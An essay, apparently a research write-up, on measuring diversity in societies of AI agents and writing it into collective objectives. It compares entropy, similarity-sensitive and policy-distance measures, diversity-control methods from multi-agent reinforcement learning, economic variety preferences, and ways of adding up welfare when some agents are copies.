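Taking similarity into account also changes which mix of agents is the most diverse. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) proves that each similarity matrix has a single highest possible diversity, which is the same at every order. The book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) adds that some mix of kinds reaches this maximum for all orders at once. When the kinds are wholly distinct, that mix is even. In the example with similarity 0.9, it is just under half librarians and just over a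 quarter each of algebraists and geometers, which scores about 2.05. Maximising this measure would therefore mean hiring more librarians than algebraists or geometers, regardless of whether the society had work for them.

Stirling's own index contains nearly the same information. Write *d*ᵢⱼ for the difference between two kinds. The index multiplies each difference by the shares of both kinds and adds up the results over all pairs of kinds:

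*S* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, counting each pair once

If the difference is 1 minus the similarity, the order-2 diversity equals 1/(1 − 2*S*), so the two measures always rank societies the same way. With wholly distinct kinds, V has an index of 1/3, which converts back to 3 effective kinds. Stirling requires a measure to be highest when all kinds are equally common, but his index can break this requirement when some pairs of kinds are more alike than others, as with the librarians.

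Stirling also lets users raise the differences and the shares to chosen powers, so that they can give disparity or balance more weight or none. He doubts that there is one correct way to combine the three properties into a single index.

### Grouping agents at every scale

The measures so far assume that someone has already sorted the agents into kinds. Balch noticed that simple entropy depends heavily on this sorting. If four robots are similar and a fifth gradually becomes less like them, the entropy stays at zero until the fifth is different enough to be put in its own group. It then jumps, and doesn't change after that however different the robot becomes.

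His solution was to sort the agents at every possible level of strictness. Begin by grouping only identical agents and calculate the entropy of the groups. Then loosen the rule slightly, so that agents at a distance of up to *h* share a group, and calculate it again. Continue until everyone is in one group. *Hierarchic social entropy* is the area under the resulting curve:

HSE = ∫ *E*(*h*) d*h*, from *h* = 0 upwards

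Suppose wholly distinct kinds are at distance 1. V's entropy then stays at 1.58 until *h* reaches 1, where the entropy drops to zero, so the hierarchic entropy is 1.58. If the algebraists and geometers are instead only 0.1 apart, they merge at *h* = 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.92, and the hierarchic entropy is 0.98. Six copies at distance 0.01 from each other have a hierarchic entropy of only 0.03.

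Huot and colleagues adapted this measure to language models by using the angle between two agents' lists of scores on the test prompts as the distance between them. This distance reflects each agent's relative strengths rather than its overall ability. Their collection of 112 real models scored 1.62, barely more than the 1.58 that three equally common, wholly distinct specialists would score. A society of fifteen invented subject experts scored 3.91, the maximum for fifteen agents.

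The researchers also checked that adding a copy of an agent doesn't raise the score. A society of three different models scored 0.654, and duplicating one of them lowered the score to 0.607. However, this society started with one model of each kind. In an uneven society, a copy can raise the score by making the numbers more even. Three identical agents and one wholly different agent score 0.81, and duplicating the different agent raises this to 0.97. Any measure that rewards balance behaves this way, so it isn't necessarily a fault, but it means a society's diversity score can rise without the society gaining a new kind of agent.

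Adding a new kind of specialist can lower hierarchic entropy. When Huot and colleagues combined the fifteen subject experts with five experts in different depths of reasoning, the score fell from 3.91 to 3.19. An expert in multi-step reasoning shares skills with both the mathematician and the doctor, so including it links those two into one group sooner. Rewarding hierarchic entropy would therefore give a designer a reason to leave out agents whose skills cross subject boundaries, and those agents may be the ones that help specialists work together.

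### Averaging the distances between policies

*System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) introduces a measure of diversity for agents trained by reinforcement learning. For each observation, an agent's policy usually assigns probabilities to many possible actions. To compare two agents, the researchers run the team several times and collect every observation its members made. They then feed each observation to both agents' policies and compare the two sets of probabilities.

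They compare the policies with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to reshape one policy's probabilities into the other's, if the probabilities are pictured as piles of earth. A more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows without limit as each policy concentrates its probability on its own action, even if the two actions are only slightly different. In the same case, the Wasserstein distance approaches the gap between the actions.

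Averaging over the observations gives a distance *d*(*i*, *j*) for each pair of agents. *System Neural Diversity*, or SND, is the average of these distances over all pairs. For *n* agents,

SND = 2 Σ *d*(*i*, *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), counting each pair once

Because both policies receive the same observations, the measure picks up lasting dispositions, not circumstances, as the definition of a specialist requires.

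Bettini and colleagues designed SND so that it doesn't grow with team size. If every agent is at distance 1 from every other, the score is 1, whether the team has three members or thirty. They tested this with simulated agents that each had their own goal. As the team grew from two agents to eight, SND stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5, while hierarchic entropy rose from 1.51 to 5.21.

SND also falls when a team gains copies of its agents. In another test, half the agents shared one goal and half shared another. SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight. Hierarchic entropy rose slightly, to 1.91, because agents with the same goal didn't learn exactly the same behaviour. If V's kinds are at distance 1 from each other, its SND is 0.8, because three of its fifteen pairs are copies. Three agents, one of each kind, would score 1.

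SND is useful for comparing how different typical teammates are in teams of different sizes, but it is a poor measure of the range of specialists. A society with one prover and one librarian scores as highly as a society with thirty completely different specialists, so rewarding SND would give no credit for the other twenty-eight. Huot and colleagues object that the average distance can also be the same for two tight, well-separated groups as for evenly scattered agents. They add that SND requires all agents to choose from the same set of actions, which rules out many societies of language models with different tools.

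### Counting independent directions

The *Vendi score* also starts with individual agents, so nobody has to sort them into kinds first. Take the table of similarities between all *n* agents and divide every entry by *n*. Then calculate the table's eigenvalues, numbers that show how much of the overall pattern lies along each independent direction. The eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the entropy formula:

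Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

The score runs from 1, if all agents are the same, to *n*, the number of agents, if no two have anything in common. V scores 3 if its three kinds are wholly distinct, and doubling the number of agents of each kind doesn't change the score. If algebraists and geometers instead have similarity 0.9, and the third kind remains distinct from both, V scores 2.16. Six relabelled copies of one agent, with similarity 0.99 between each pair, score 1.06.

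*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* points out that Hill numbers require us to know how common each species is, which limits their use outside ecology. The Vendi score doesn't require this, so it suits a society whose agents no one has classified. But it still needs a similarity for every pair of agents, and errors in those similarities affect it just as much.

### Measures that ignore numbers

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a diversity measure that considers only the differences between kinds, which may suit someone who cares that a kind exists but not how many members it has. The calculation removes one kind, finds the diversity of the rest, and adds the distance from the removed kind to its nearest remaining neighbour. The diversity of the whole set is the highest total found by doing this for each kind in turn.

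If a single kind scores zero, V scores 2 when its kinds are wholly distinct and 1.1 when algebraists and geometers are 0.1 apart. Six near-copies, each 0.01 from the others, score 0.05. A society of 98 provers, one programmer and one librarian scores as highly as V, which is right if one of each is enough. Stirling objects that Weitzman's measure assumes differences branch like a family tree, which differences between technologies seldom do. Skills don't fit a tree well either, since an agent that writes software to check proofs belongs on two branches. The measure could be applied to experiences instead of skills.

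Measures that compare kinds only in pairs can also miss differences between societies. Van Dam imagines three industries, each employing three occupations. In one case, all three industries share one occupation and no two share any other, so there are seven occupations in total. In the other, each pair of industries shares a different occupation, so there are six. In both cases, any two industries share one of the five occupations they employ between them, so every pair has a similarity of 1/5. Stirling's index is therefore 4/15 in both, and any other measure based only on those similarities will also be the same for both.

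Van Dam's alternative divides the effective number of occupations in the whole economy by the average effective number within an industry. This gives 2.08 for the first case and 1.89 for the second. The same difference could arise among three agents with three tools each.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe measure diversity by members' attributes instead of using pairs. Baum and Owe describe this measure as the number of attributes that the elements of a system have. More generally, each attribute can have its own weight, and the society's score is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. If every occupation has a weight of 1, van Dam's cases score 7 and 6. For agents, the attributes might be abilities such as proving theorems, writing software and finding papers. Adding a copy of an existing agent doesn't raise the score, because the society already has all of that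 agent's abilities.

Counting the abilities a society covers is a good way to measure its range of specialists, but only if the list of abilities is sensible. A coding agent adds one point if an engineer lists programming as one ability, but may add ten if the list contains ten programming languages. The measure also doesn't require separate specialists, since one generalist with every ability scores as highly as a society with one expert for each.

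### Different without being good at anything

None of these measures assesses how well the agents perform. A team can score highly because its members make different mistakes. For example, Huot and colleagues, in their rules for language models, set the distance between an agent that fails every prompt and every other agent at the maximum, because the failing agent has no profile to compare. Taken literally, this rule makes even two broken agents maximally different from each other. If three of the six copies in H stopped working, its hierarchic entropy would rise from 0 to 1.79, higher than V's 1.58.

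In *Diversity and Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa tried to separate useful differences between robots from other differences. They simulated two to six robots that had to pull four sticks out of the ground. Each stick was too long for one robot, so the first robot to find it had to lift it partway and wait for help. Each robot had a *gripping time*, the longest it would wait before it gave up and looked elsewhere. All the robots started with the same gripping time and could adjust it as they learned.

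If the team had no more robots than sticks, each robot could end up holding a different stick and waiting for help that never came. Such a team did better if some robots waited longer while others gave up sooner and went to help. With five or six robots, at least one robot was always free, so waiting a long time was a good strategy for every robot.

The researchers measured diversity with Balch's entropy, applied to the gripping times. They then defined the degree of specialization as

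*s* = corr(*d*, *r*) × *d*

where *d* is the team's diversity, *r* is its performance, and corr(*d*, *r*) is the correlation between them over the course of learning. If the team did better whenever its members became more different, all of the diversity counts as specialization. If the differences made no difference to performance, none of it does.

Specialization was much lower with five or six robots than with two to four. Diversity fell less clearly, because the robots' gripping times still drifted apart as they learned, even when they no longer needed to differ. Someone measuring only diversity would therefore have missed the point at which different roles stopped being useful. In larger simulations, where four robots had to pull a stick together, the robots in small teams ended up with nearly the same gripping time. Li and colleagues compare these teams to a company with far more jobs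 than employees, where everyone has to do a bit of everything.

The correlation between diversity and performance can mislead, because robots that start out identical and untrained often become both more different and more skilled as they learn, even if neither change causes the other. Ruling this out would require deliberately raising or lowering the team's diversity and checking whether performance changes too. The measure also requires a record of learning, which a society assembled from already trained language models doesn't have.

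A measure based on current performance can also understate how useful a difference between agents is. Bettini and colleagues simulated two robots flying north together, one shaped so that it could shelter the other from the wind. When a headwind began partway through training, robots with separate policies learned to fly one behind the other. After the wind stopped, they earned no more than robots with a shared policy, but their SND showed that they still behaved differently. When the wind returned, they earned the full reward at once because they had kept the formation.

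Li and colleagues' measure has a deeper problem for someone who values a range of specialists as an end, because it counts differences between agents as positive only if they help the team and as negative if they hurt it. If a society became less productive as it moved from H towards V, the measure would treat V's diversity as negative specialization. That is sensible if diversity is only a means, but a diversity term based on this measure would reward nothing that the ordinary score doesn't already cover.

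A better test for the end claim would check that each agent does its own kind of work well, whether or not the society needs more of it. An engineer could set a minimum standard for each kind of work and calculate diversity using only the agents that meet it. This would give one score for whether the agents are competent and another for how varied the competent ones are.

### The measures side by side

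The table compares the measures on V and on six relabelled copies, which have similarity 0.99. "Two kinds alike" means two of V's kinds have similarity 0.9. Distance is 1 minus similarity. Scores in different rows are on different scales.

| Measure | V, kinds wholly distinct | V, two kinds alike | Six relabelled copies | Ignores relabelled copies? | Rewards balance? | Needs a similarity matrix? |
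|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of kinds | 3 | 3 | 6 | no | no | no |
| Shannon entropy | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.58 | no | yes | no |
| Hill number, order 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | no | yes | no |
| Similarity-sensitive diversity, order 2 | 3 | 1.875 | 1.01 | almost | yes | yes |
| Sum of weighted differences | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.004 | almost | yes | yes, as distances |
| Hierarchic social entropy | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.03 | almost | yes | yes, as distances |
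| System Neural Diversity | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.01 | almost | yes | yes, as distances |
| Vendi score | 3 | 2.16 | 1.06 | almost | yes | yes |
| Weitzman's measure | 2 | 1.1 | 0.05 | almost | no | yes, as distances |
| Weighted attributes | depends on the list | depends on the list | same as one agent | yes | no | no, but needs a list of attributes |

The similarity-sensitive measure of order 2 seems the best general choice for a diversity term. It gives an effective number of kinds, barely changes when relabelled copies are added, and is simple enough to check by hand. Weitzman's measure or a list of attributes is better for someone who wants only one of each kind. In either case, most of the work is deciding how similar the agents are.

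### Who fills in the matrix

The mathematics allows almost any measure of similarity. *Entropy and Diversity* makes no assumption about which one to use, so it could be genetic or based on what species do. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) gives several options for living things. One can treat all species as completely distinct, measure how much of their evolutionary history two species share, or use their positions in a taxonomy.

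AI agents have rough equivalents of each, and these can give completely different results. The literature agent and the coding agent in the mathematics workspace may run on the same language model. If so, they are nearly identical by ancestry but wholly distinct by job description. Their scores on a common set of tasks might put them anywhere in between, depending on whether the tasks let them use their own tools. Huot and colleagues warn that their diversity estimates could mislead if the test prompts don't resemble the work that agents will do.

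Even after agreeing on a distance, engineers still have to choose how to convert it to a similarity. SND's distances have no upper limit, but a similarity matrix needs numbers between 0 and 1. A common method is to set the similarity to exp(−*kd*), where *d* is the distance and *k* is a constant. Three agents at distance 1.5 from each other then have an order-2 diversity of 2.07 if *k* is 1, but only 1.10 if *k* is 0.1, so the same agents can count as about two kinds or barely more than one, depending on *k*.

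How to judge the similarity between agents depends on why diversity matters. If the purpose is to protect against shared faults, agents should count as similar when they fail on the same tasks, and common ancestry is good evidence of that. If a range of achievements matters for its own sake, agents should count as similar when they do similar kinds of work well. Someone who agrees with Livermore that only varied experiences have final value would need to know how similar the agents' experiences are, which none of these tests can show. Agents that differ only in trivial ways, such as in their names or file formats, should have a similarity of 1 in the matrix.

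Someone has to take responsibility for choosing between these grounds, because the choice can't be made by measurement. The designer knows the agents best, but the people who want the society's work should also have a say, because they lose output when the objective favours diversity. Companies that supply the agents shouldn't decide, since each benefits if its own product counts as unlike the others. Whoever decides should do so before training, because otherwise it is tempting to adjust the similarities until the preferred society scores highest.

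Where people disagree, Stirling suggests calculating the results under each point of view and comparing them. Every similarity matrix makes V at least as diverse as H, but the size of the gap can determine which society scores higher. Suppose V trails H by 6 units before a diversity term adds 4 units for each effective kind. If V's kinds are wholly distinct, it gains 8 units over H and scores higher. If two of its kinds have similarity 0.9, it gains only 3.5, and H still scores higher.

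## Writing diversity into the collective objective

A designer who can measure how wide a range of specialists a society has must still decide how that measure should affect the collective utility. The designer can add a bonus for diversity, hold the society at a set level of it, or reward each agent for being distinguishable from the others. Economists instead score the society's products with a formula that favours a mixture, but this formula can give six identical generalists the same score as a team of specialists.

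### A bonus for each effective kind

The most direct method adds a diversity term to output:

*W* = *Y* + *λD*

Here *Y* is the society's output, *D* is its effective number of kinds, and *λ* is the value of each effective kind in units of output. The engineer fixes the similarity matrix, measures the output of each candidate society, calculates *D*, and picks the society with the highest *W*.

If the kinds are wholly distinct, H scores 60 + *λ* and V scores 54 + 3*λ*. V has two more effective kinds and 6 fewer units of output, so it beats H when *λ* exceeds 3. If two of V's kinds have similarity 0.9, V has 1.875 effective kinds, and *λ* must exceed about 6.9 for V to beat H. The break-even value is always the output lost divided by the number of effective kinds gained.

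The three kinds in V contribute 10, 9 and 8 units per agent, and an engineer with six places to fill could also combine them in other proportions. The table lists each mixture that is best for some value of *λ*, assuming the kinds are wholly distinct.

| Agents of each kind | Output | Effective kinds | Best when *λ* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 (society H) | 60 | 1 | below 2.5 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 58 | 1.8 | 2.5 to 2.59 |
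| 3, 2, 1 | 56 | 2.57 | 2.59 to 4.67 |
| 2, 2, 2 (society V) | 54 | 3 | above 4.67 |

At a *λ* of 3.5, V beats H, but the 3, 2, 1 mixture beats both. The mixture has most of V's diversity and gives up only 4 units, while V gives up 6. An engineer who compares only H and V could therefore give up more units than necessary for diversity.

The bonus works for any society whose output and similarities the engineer can measure, including one built from language models that are already trained, but the right *λ* depends on the society's size. A thousand copies of H produce 60,000 units and a thousand copies of V produce 54,000, but the effective numbers are still 1 and 3, so V scores higher only if *λ* exceeds 3,000. The bonus also gives 3*λ* to an idle society with three kinds of agent. Multiplying output by a power of *D* avoids both problems. V then beats H at any size if the power is above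 about 0.096, and an idle society scores zero.

If the agents are still learning, the engineer must also decide who gets the bonus. One option is to credit each agent with the difference it makes to *D*. In the 3, 2, 1 mixture, removing the only agent of the third kind lowers *D* by 0.65, while removing one of the three best specialists raises it by 0.21. The best specialists would then have a reason to retrain as a rarer kind, until the lost output outweighs the gain.

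### Holding diversity at a set level

*Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) instead presents Diversity Control (DiCo), a method that builds a chosen level of diversity into the agents' policies themselves. The designer sets this level as a value of System Neural Diversity (SND), the average distance between two agents' policies.

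Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own:

*π*ᵢ(*o*) = *π*ₛ(*o*) + (*T*/*C*) × *δ*ᵢ(*o*)

For an observation *o*, *π*ₛ is the shared part and *δ*ᵢ is agent *i*'s deviation from it. *T* is the target diversity, and *C* is the diversity the deviations would have without rescaling.

Suppose two robots make the same observation and the shared part gives an eastward push of 0.5. Their own deviations are +0.2 and −0.2, so their pushes would be 0.4 apart. If the target is 1.2, DiCo multiplies both deviations by 3. The pushes become 1.1 and −0.1, which are 1.2 apart.

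This works in general because the shared part is the same for every agent, so it cancels out when we subtract one policy from another. Multiplying all the deviations by *T*/*C* therefore multiplies every distance by *T*/*C*, which changes the average distance from *C* to *T*.

During training, DiCo recalculates *C* from each new batch of observations and blends it with the previous estimate to keep it stable. After training, the scaling factor stays fixed. Because DiCo fixes only the average diversity, agents can learn where to differ. In a task where two agents had to reach different goals, they learned to differ most between the goals, where they needed to move in opposite directions, and to act alike where both goals lay in the same direction.

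Bettini and colleagues prefer DiCo to a diversity reward because an added reward changes what the agents are learning to do, can interfere with the task reward, and may need retuning for every new task. DiCo does need a small penalty added to the reward when actions have a maximum size. The penalty discourages agents from meeting the diversity target by choosing different actions beyond the maximum, which the simulator then cuts back to the same action.

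DiCo doesn't change the task reward, but it can reduce performance because it rules out some policies. In one experiment, both agents had to reach the same goal, so the best diversity was zero. Reward fell and training became less stable as the diversity target rose. At a target of 1, only one agent reached the goal, because the other had to do something completely different.

DiCo also can't directly hold a team at three effective kinds. Its proof requires a measure that doubles when all the deviations double, and the effective number of kinds doesn't, since it can't exceed the number of agents. Balch's hierarchic entropy meets this requirement, so it would be a better choice than SND for a designer who cares about the range of kinds.

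A designer can set a minimum or a maximum instead of an exact value. For the six-agent societies, a minimum of three effective kinds would rule out H and select V, even if V's output were 20 instead of 54. A fixed level protects diversity more firmly than a bonus, but it doesn't limit how much output is lost.

### What controlled diversity did for teams

In several tasks, forcing agents to differ more than they would on their own improved their performance. In one task, four agents started together and had to eat four scattered pieces of food. Agents with a diversity target of zero moved from piece to piece as a group. Agents free to choose their own level of diversity did better, but at the end of training two of them still sometimes went for the same piece. With a target of 6, each agent headed straight for a different piece.

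In a game of tag, two chasers with unconstrained policies settled at a diversity of about 0.3 and simply ran at their opponent. Setting a diversity target of 0.6 nearly doubled their reward. One chaser would follow the opponent round an obstacle while the other went the opposite way to cut it off. But when four agents had to push a box from the inside, those with targets of 0 and 0.1 learned fastest, and a target of 1.2 slowed them down. These comparisons rest on three to five training runs each.

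Bettini and colleagues used the same method in their football study. They rated teams from −1, for conceding in every match, to 1, for scoring in every match. In five-a-side games without kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged about 1 against scripted opponents, compared with 0.75 for uniform teams. The best diverse team then played the best uniform team 10,000 times and won 50.6% of the matches. The uniform team may not have won all the rest, because matches could end without a goal.

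The researchers also gave players different bodies: a large, slow goalkeeper, medium defenders, and small, fast attackers. They trained the teams in one formation and then lined the players up in random order. The diverse players kept the roles that suited their bodies. The uniform players had inferred their roles from their starting positions, so they all began to play the same way.

Diversity also helped agents find rare rewards. Four agents started at a crossroads whose corridors had lengths in the ratio 1:2:3:2. They saw only their immediate surroundings and earned a reward only for reaching food at the far ends. Only teams with a high minimum diversity found all the food, even at the end of the longest corridor. Uniform agents given identifying numbers could learn different routes, but they learned more slowly and earned less. Each result covers six training runs.

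A third experiment tested recovery from disruption. Two agents of different sizes, joined by a rod, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. After 100 rounds of training, one gap became too narrow for the larger agent, and every team's success rate fell to about 50%. Agents with separate policies learned to send the larger agent through the larger gap, but agents with a shared policy never did. The researchers widened the narrow gap at round 700 and narrowed it again at round 900. Teams with separate policies were unaffected by the second narrowing, while teams with a shared policy fell back to their level after the first. The researchers set no diversity target in this experiment, so the results support letting agents differ but don't show that forcing them to differ would help.

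### Diversity within groups and targets that adjust themselves

DiCo applies one target to the whole team, which suits society V poorly because V has two agents of each kind. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Diversity Control*, calculate diversity separately within and between groups that the designer chooses in advance:

*S* = (1 − *α*) × (average diversity within groups) + *α* × (average diversity between groups)

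They then rescale the policies as DiCo does. When *α* is high, differing from members of the same group adds little to the score. If *α* is 0.9 and V's three kinds are at distance 1 from each other, V scores 0.9, and making all six agents different would raise this only to 1. The method therefore allows copies within a kind, though it doesn't require group members to behave alike.

Yang and colleagues tested this with five, six or seven chasers divided into two groups, with each group assigned to one of two fleeing opponents. Teams trained with DiCo often chased the same opponent and left the other alone. The new method raised average reward by up to 47.1%, and shortened games by 12.82% in a variant where chasers had to wear down a shield. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the designer supplied it with the number of groups the task needed.

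In *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Jerath (2026) try to remove the need to choose a target. Their method repeatedly moves DiCo's target slightly up and down, checks whether the team's reward rises or falls with it, and then shifts the target in the direction that improves the reward.

The researchers gave three agents one, two or three goals. With three goals, diversity settled at about 1.2 to 1.3, whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1. With two goals it settled at about 0.8, and with one goal it fell to nearly zero. The teams did about as well as teams with the best of nine fixed diversity targets, but finding the best target required training a separate team for each one. The method can get stuck at a diversity level that is better than nearby levels but not the best overall.

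If the goal is better output, this clearly improves on guessing a target. But it eliminates diversity wherever diversity doesn't increase reward, so it treats diversity purely as a means. A designer who also values diversity as an end could have the same controller maximise reward plus *λ* times diversity, which would preserve some diversity if *λ* were large enough.

### Rewarding agents for being distinguishable

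Another approach is to reward agents when an observer could tell them apart by what they do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with *mutual information*, the amount that one thing reveals about another:

*I* = the average of log₂ [*p*(*τ* | *i*) / *p*(*τ*)]

Here *τ* is a record of what an agent observed and did, *p*(*τ* | *i*) is the probability that agent *i* would produce that record, and *p*(*τ*) is the probability that a randomly chosen agent would.

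In H, a record can't be used to tell which copy produced it, so *I* is 0. If V's three kinds always behave differently and copies of the same kind behave the same, each record narrows the possibilities from six agents to two, and *I* is 1.58 bits. If all six agents were recognisable, *I* would be 2.58 bits.

The exact quantity is hard to calculate, so the researchers reward agents for an approximation at each step. An agent earns more if its preferences among actions differ from the average agent's. It also earns more if knowing which agent it is makes its next observation easier to predict. The total reward is

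*r* = *r*ₜ + *βr*ᵈ

where *r*ₜ is the task reward, *r*ᵈ is the diversity reward, and *β* sets its weight.

Li and colleagues also limited diversity. Each agent rates its possible actions by adding a score from a shared network to a score from its own network, and training penalises large scores from its own network. Agents therefore rely on shared knowledge unless differing is useful enough to outweigh the penalty. In a game where four agents collected dots from four rooms, the individual networks mattered most on the way to the rooms, when agents needed to separate, and the shared network mattered most inside, where every agent had to search in much the same way.

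The method outperformed four earlier ones on three football exercises and four very difficult battles from the video game StarCraft II, and did about as well as them on two easier battles. In one of the difficult battles, six soldiers faced 24 enemies. One soldier learned to lure most of the enemies away and die, which gave the others time to defeat the remaining enemies in smaller groups. Removing the penalty on individual scores made the teams much worse, both in this battle and in a football counterattack, and the researchers concluded that too much diversity harms cooperation. They ran each test five times.

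This reward suits reinforcement learning, where agents that share a network tend to learn the same behavior. It suits a society of specialists less well, because it keeps rewarding V's two algebraists for becoming different from each other. It also rewards any reliable difference, even a pointless one. An agent could earn the reward by always taking its first step to the left, and a language model could earn it by ending every message with the same odd phrase.

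*R3DM* (2025) instead uses the mutual information between an agent's *role* and its future behaviour. In its example, the reward encourages drones to spread out across two fires. Agents with the same role presumably have less reason to differ, so this version is closer to rewarding a range of different kinds of agent. Whether the roles are useful still depends on the task reward.

### A taste for variety in what agents produce

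Economists have long had a formula that favours a mixture. Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, asked whether a market would supply the best kinds and quantities of goods when there are economies of scale. Making one product in bulk is cheap, but buyers may prefer smaller amounts of several products. If *x*ₖ is the amount of product *k*, a standard way to represent this preference is

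*U* = (Σ *x*ₖ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* between 0 and 1

If *ρ* is 1, only the total number of units matters. With a lower *ρ*, each additional unit of one product adds less relative to a unit of another, so a mixture of products scores higher than the same total of a single product.

Suppose an agent society has a budget of 60 units, setting up each kind of product takes 5 units, and *ρ* is 1/2. If the society makes *K* kinds in equal amounts, 60 − 5*K* units are left for production, and the score is *K*(60 − 5*K*).

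| Kinds of product | Amount of each | Total amount | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 135 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 | 175 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 180 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 25 | 175 |

Six kinds of specialist agent are best, although the society then produces barely half as much as it would with one kind. A seventh would add variety, but not enough to justify setting it up.

The parameter *ρ* determines both how well one product can replace another and how much extra variety is worth. Benassy (1996), in *Taste for Variety and Optimum Production Patterns in Monopolistic Competition*, criticises this kind of model for arbitrarily linking the taste for variety to companies' market power. The parameter affects market power because a company can charge more when its product is hard to replace. A designer of agent societies can set the value of variety separately by multiplying the score by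 a power of *K*, which does not change how replaceable the products are.

The formula suits a society whose users want proofs, programs and literature reviews in reasonable proportions, and it needs no similarity matrix for the agents. But it takes no account of the agents themselves, so six identical generalists who each spend a third of their time on each kind of work and produce the same totals as V get the same score as V. Amir and colleagues found no heterogeneity gain for the same reason when a task's score was the average of divisible efforts.

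Specialists can still score higher than generalists under this formula if switching between kinds of work takes effort. Suppose all agents are equally productive, each has 10 units of effort, and an agent must spend 1 unit preparing for each kind of work it does. Six specialists, two for each kind, have 54 units left and score 162 with *ρ* at 1/2. Six generalists who each do all three kinds have 42 left and score 126. The specialists score higher here only because they produce more, so the two societies would score the same if preparation took no effort.

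### Three societies under each objective

The difference is easiest to see if we add a society G, made up of six copies of one generalist. G produces 20, 18 and 16 units of the three kinds of work, the same as V. In the table, the bonus has a *λ* of 3.5, the reward for being distinguishable is 4 units of output per bit, and *ρ* is 1/2.

| Objective | H | V | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output plus a bonus for effective kinds | 63.5 | 64.5 | 57.5 |
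| Output, with at least three effective kinds | not allowed | 54 | not allowed |
| Output plus a reward for being distinguishable | 60 | 60.3 | 54 |
| Formula that favours mixed products | 60 | 161.7 | 161.7 |

The formula for mixed products is the only one that doesn't distinguish V from G. That may be fine for someone who values a range of *achievements*, since G achieves everything that V does, but valuing a range of *specialists* requires a term calculated from the agents.

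### Setting the price

*λ* is best thought of as the most output that the society should give up for one more effective kind. The designer can first work out the best output at each level of diversity, as in the table of six-agent mixtures, and then ask the people who will bear the loss how much they would accept.

Suppose the users of a mathematics workspace would give up at most 7 units to go from one effective kind to three. Then *λ* is 3.5, and the best society is the 3, 2, 1 mixture, for which they give up only 4 units. If they would give up at most 4 units for the same change, *λ* is 2 and the society should stay uniform.

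With a constant *λ*, the thirtieth kind adds as much value as the third. Many people will think that further kinds matter less, and they can replace *D* with its logarithm. Each doubling of the number of kinds then adds the same amount, and V beats H when the weight is above about 5.5. Users worried about a badly chosen weight can also limit the total loss. If they require at least 56 units, for instance, the society can't go beyond the 3, 2, 1 mixture however high *λ* is.

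Setting a fixed level of diversity also implies a minimum *λ*, even if nobody states it. Moving from the 3, 2, 1 mixture to V gives up 2 units and adds 0.43 effective kinds, or 4.67 units per kind. A designer who insists on three effective kinds is therefore acting as though *λ* were at least 4.67, and should check whether the users would agree to that value.

Cases where diversity lowers the reward, such as when two agents have to reach the same goal, show whether an objective treats diversity as an end. In these cases, Patel and Jerath's controller gives up diversity. DiCo with a fixed target keeps it at a lower reward, as would a large enough diversity bonus. An objective that never trades reward for diversity favors diversity only when it raises the reward or, at most, as a tie-breaker between options with equal reward.

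However, a designer may accept a loss for diversity without valuing it as an end. They may reward diversity early in training to help agents explore and then reduce *β* to zero, or keep a specialist at a loss in case conditions change. In both cases, they accept a loss now for better results later. They value diversity as an end only if they would still accept a loss for more kinds of agents after including these later benefits in *Y*, and *λ* should reflect only that remaining loss.

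## Adding up the agents' welfare when some are copies

An agent society's output matters to the people who use it, and the agents' own welfare may matter too, though it is unsettled whether AI agents have any. Kent (2019) notes in *Replication Ethics* that we have no firm facts about consciousness, so we can't tell whether even a faithful software emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

If the agents do have welfare and the numbers for societies H and V measure it, the designer has to combine six welfare levels into one score and decide whether a copy's welfare counts in full. If every agent is equally likely to have welfare, uncertainty about whether they have it shrinks both expected totals by the same proportion and doesn't change their order.

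### Concave over agents or over kinds

G, the society of six identical generalists, has a total welfare of 54, the same as V's, but each of its agents has a welfare of 9.

| Way of scoring | H | V | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Product | 1,000,000 | 518,400 | 531,441 |
| Minimum | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Sum of the square roots of each agent's welfare | 18.97 | 17.98 | 18.00 |
| Sum of the square roots of each kind's total | 7.75 | 12.71 | 7.35 |

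The first four rules rank H above V because they depend only on welfare levels and nobody in V has more than 10. Only the last rule ranks V higher.

The last two rules both use a square root, which is a *concave* function, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Under the rule that applies it to each agent's welfare, a unit counts for more if it goes to an agent that has little. This rule ranks G slightly above V because they have the same total and G shares it equally. The other rule applies the square root to each kind's total, so a unit counts for more if it goes to a *kind* that has little. The sixth copy in H then adds only 0.67 to the score, while a first librarian with a welfare of 8 would add 2.83.

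A welfare function that is concave in each individual agent's welfare gives priority to the worst-off, which favors equality among agents but doesn't protect a range of specialists. A designer who wants that diversity needs a function that is concave in the welfare of each kind of agent, with copies counted as one kind.

Adding up the square roots of each kind's total is still a poor rule. If someone gives H's six copies six different titles and counts each as a kind, H scores 18.97 and beats V. The square root also has no upper limit, so seventeen copies of the best specialist score 13.04 and beat V without any relabelling. A better rule needs a measure of similarity, a reason for giving copies less weight at all, and perhaps a ceiling on what copies can add.

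### What a repeated life adds

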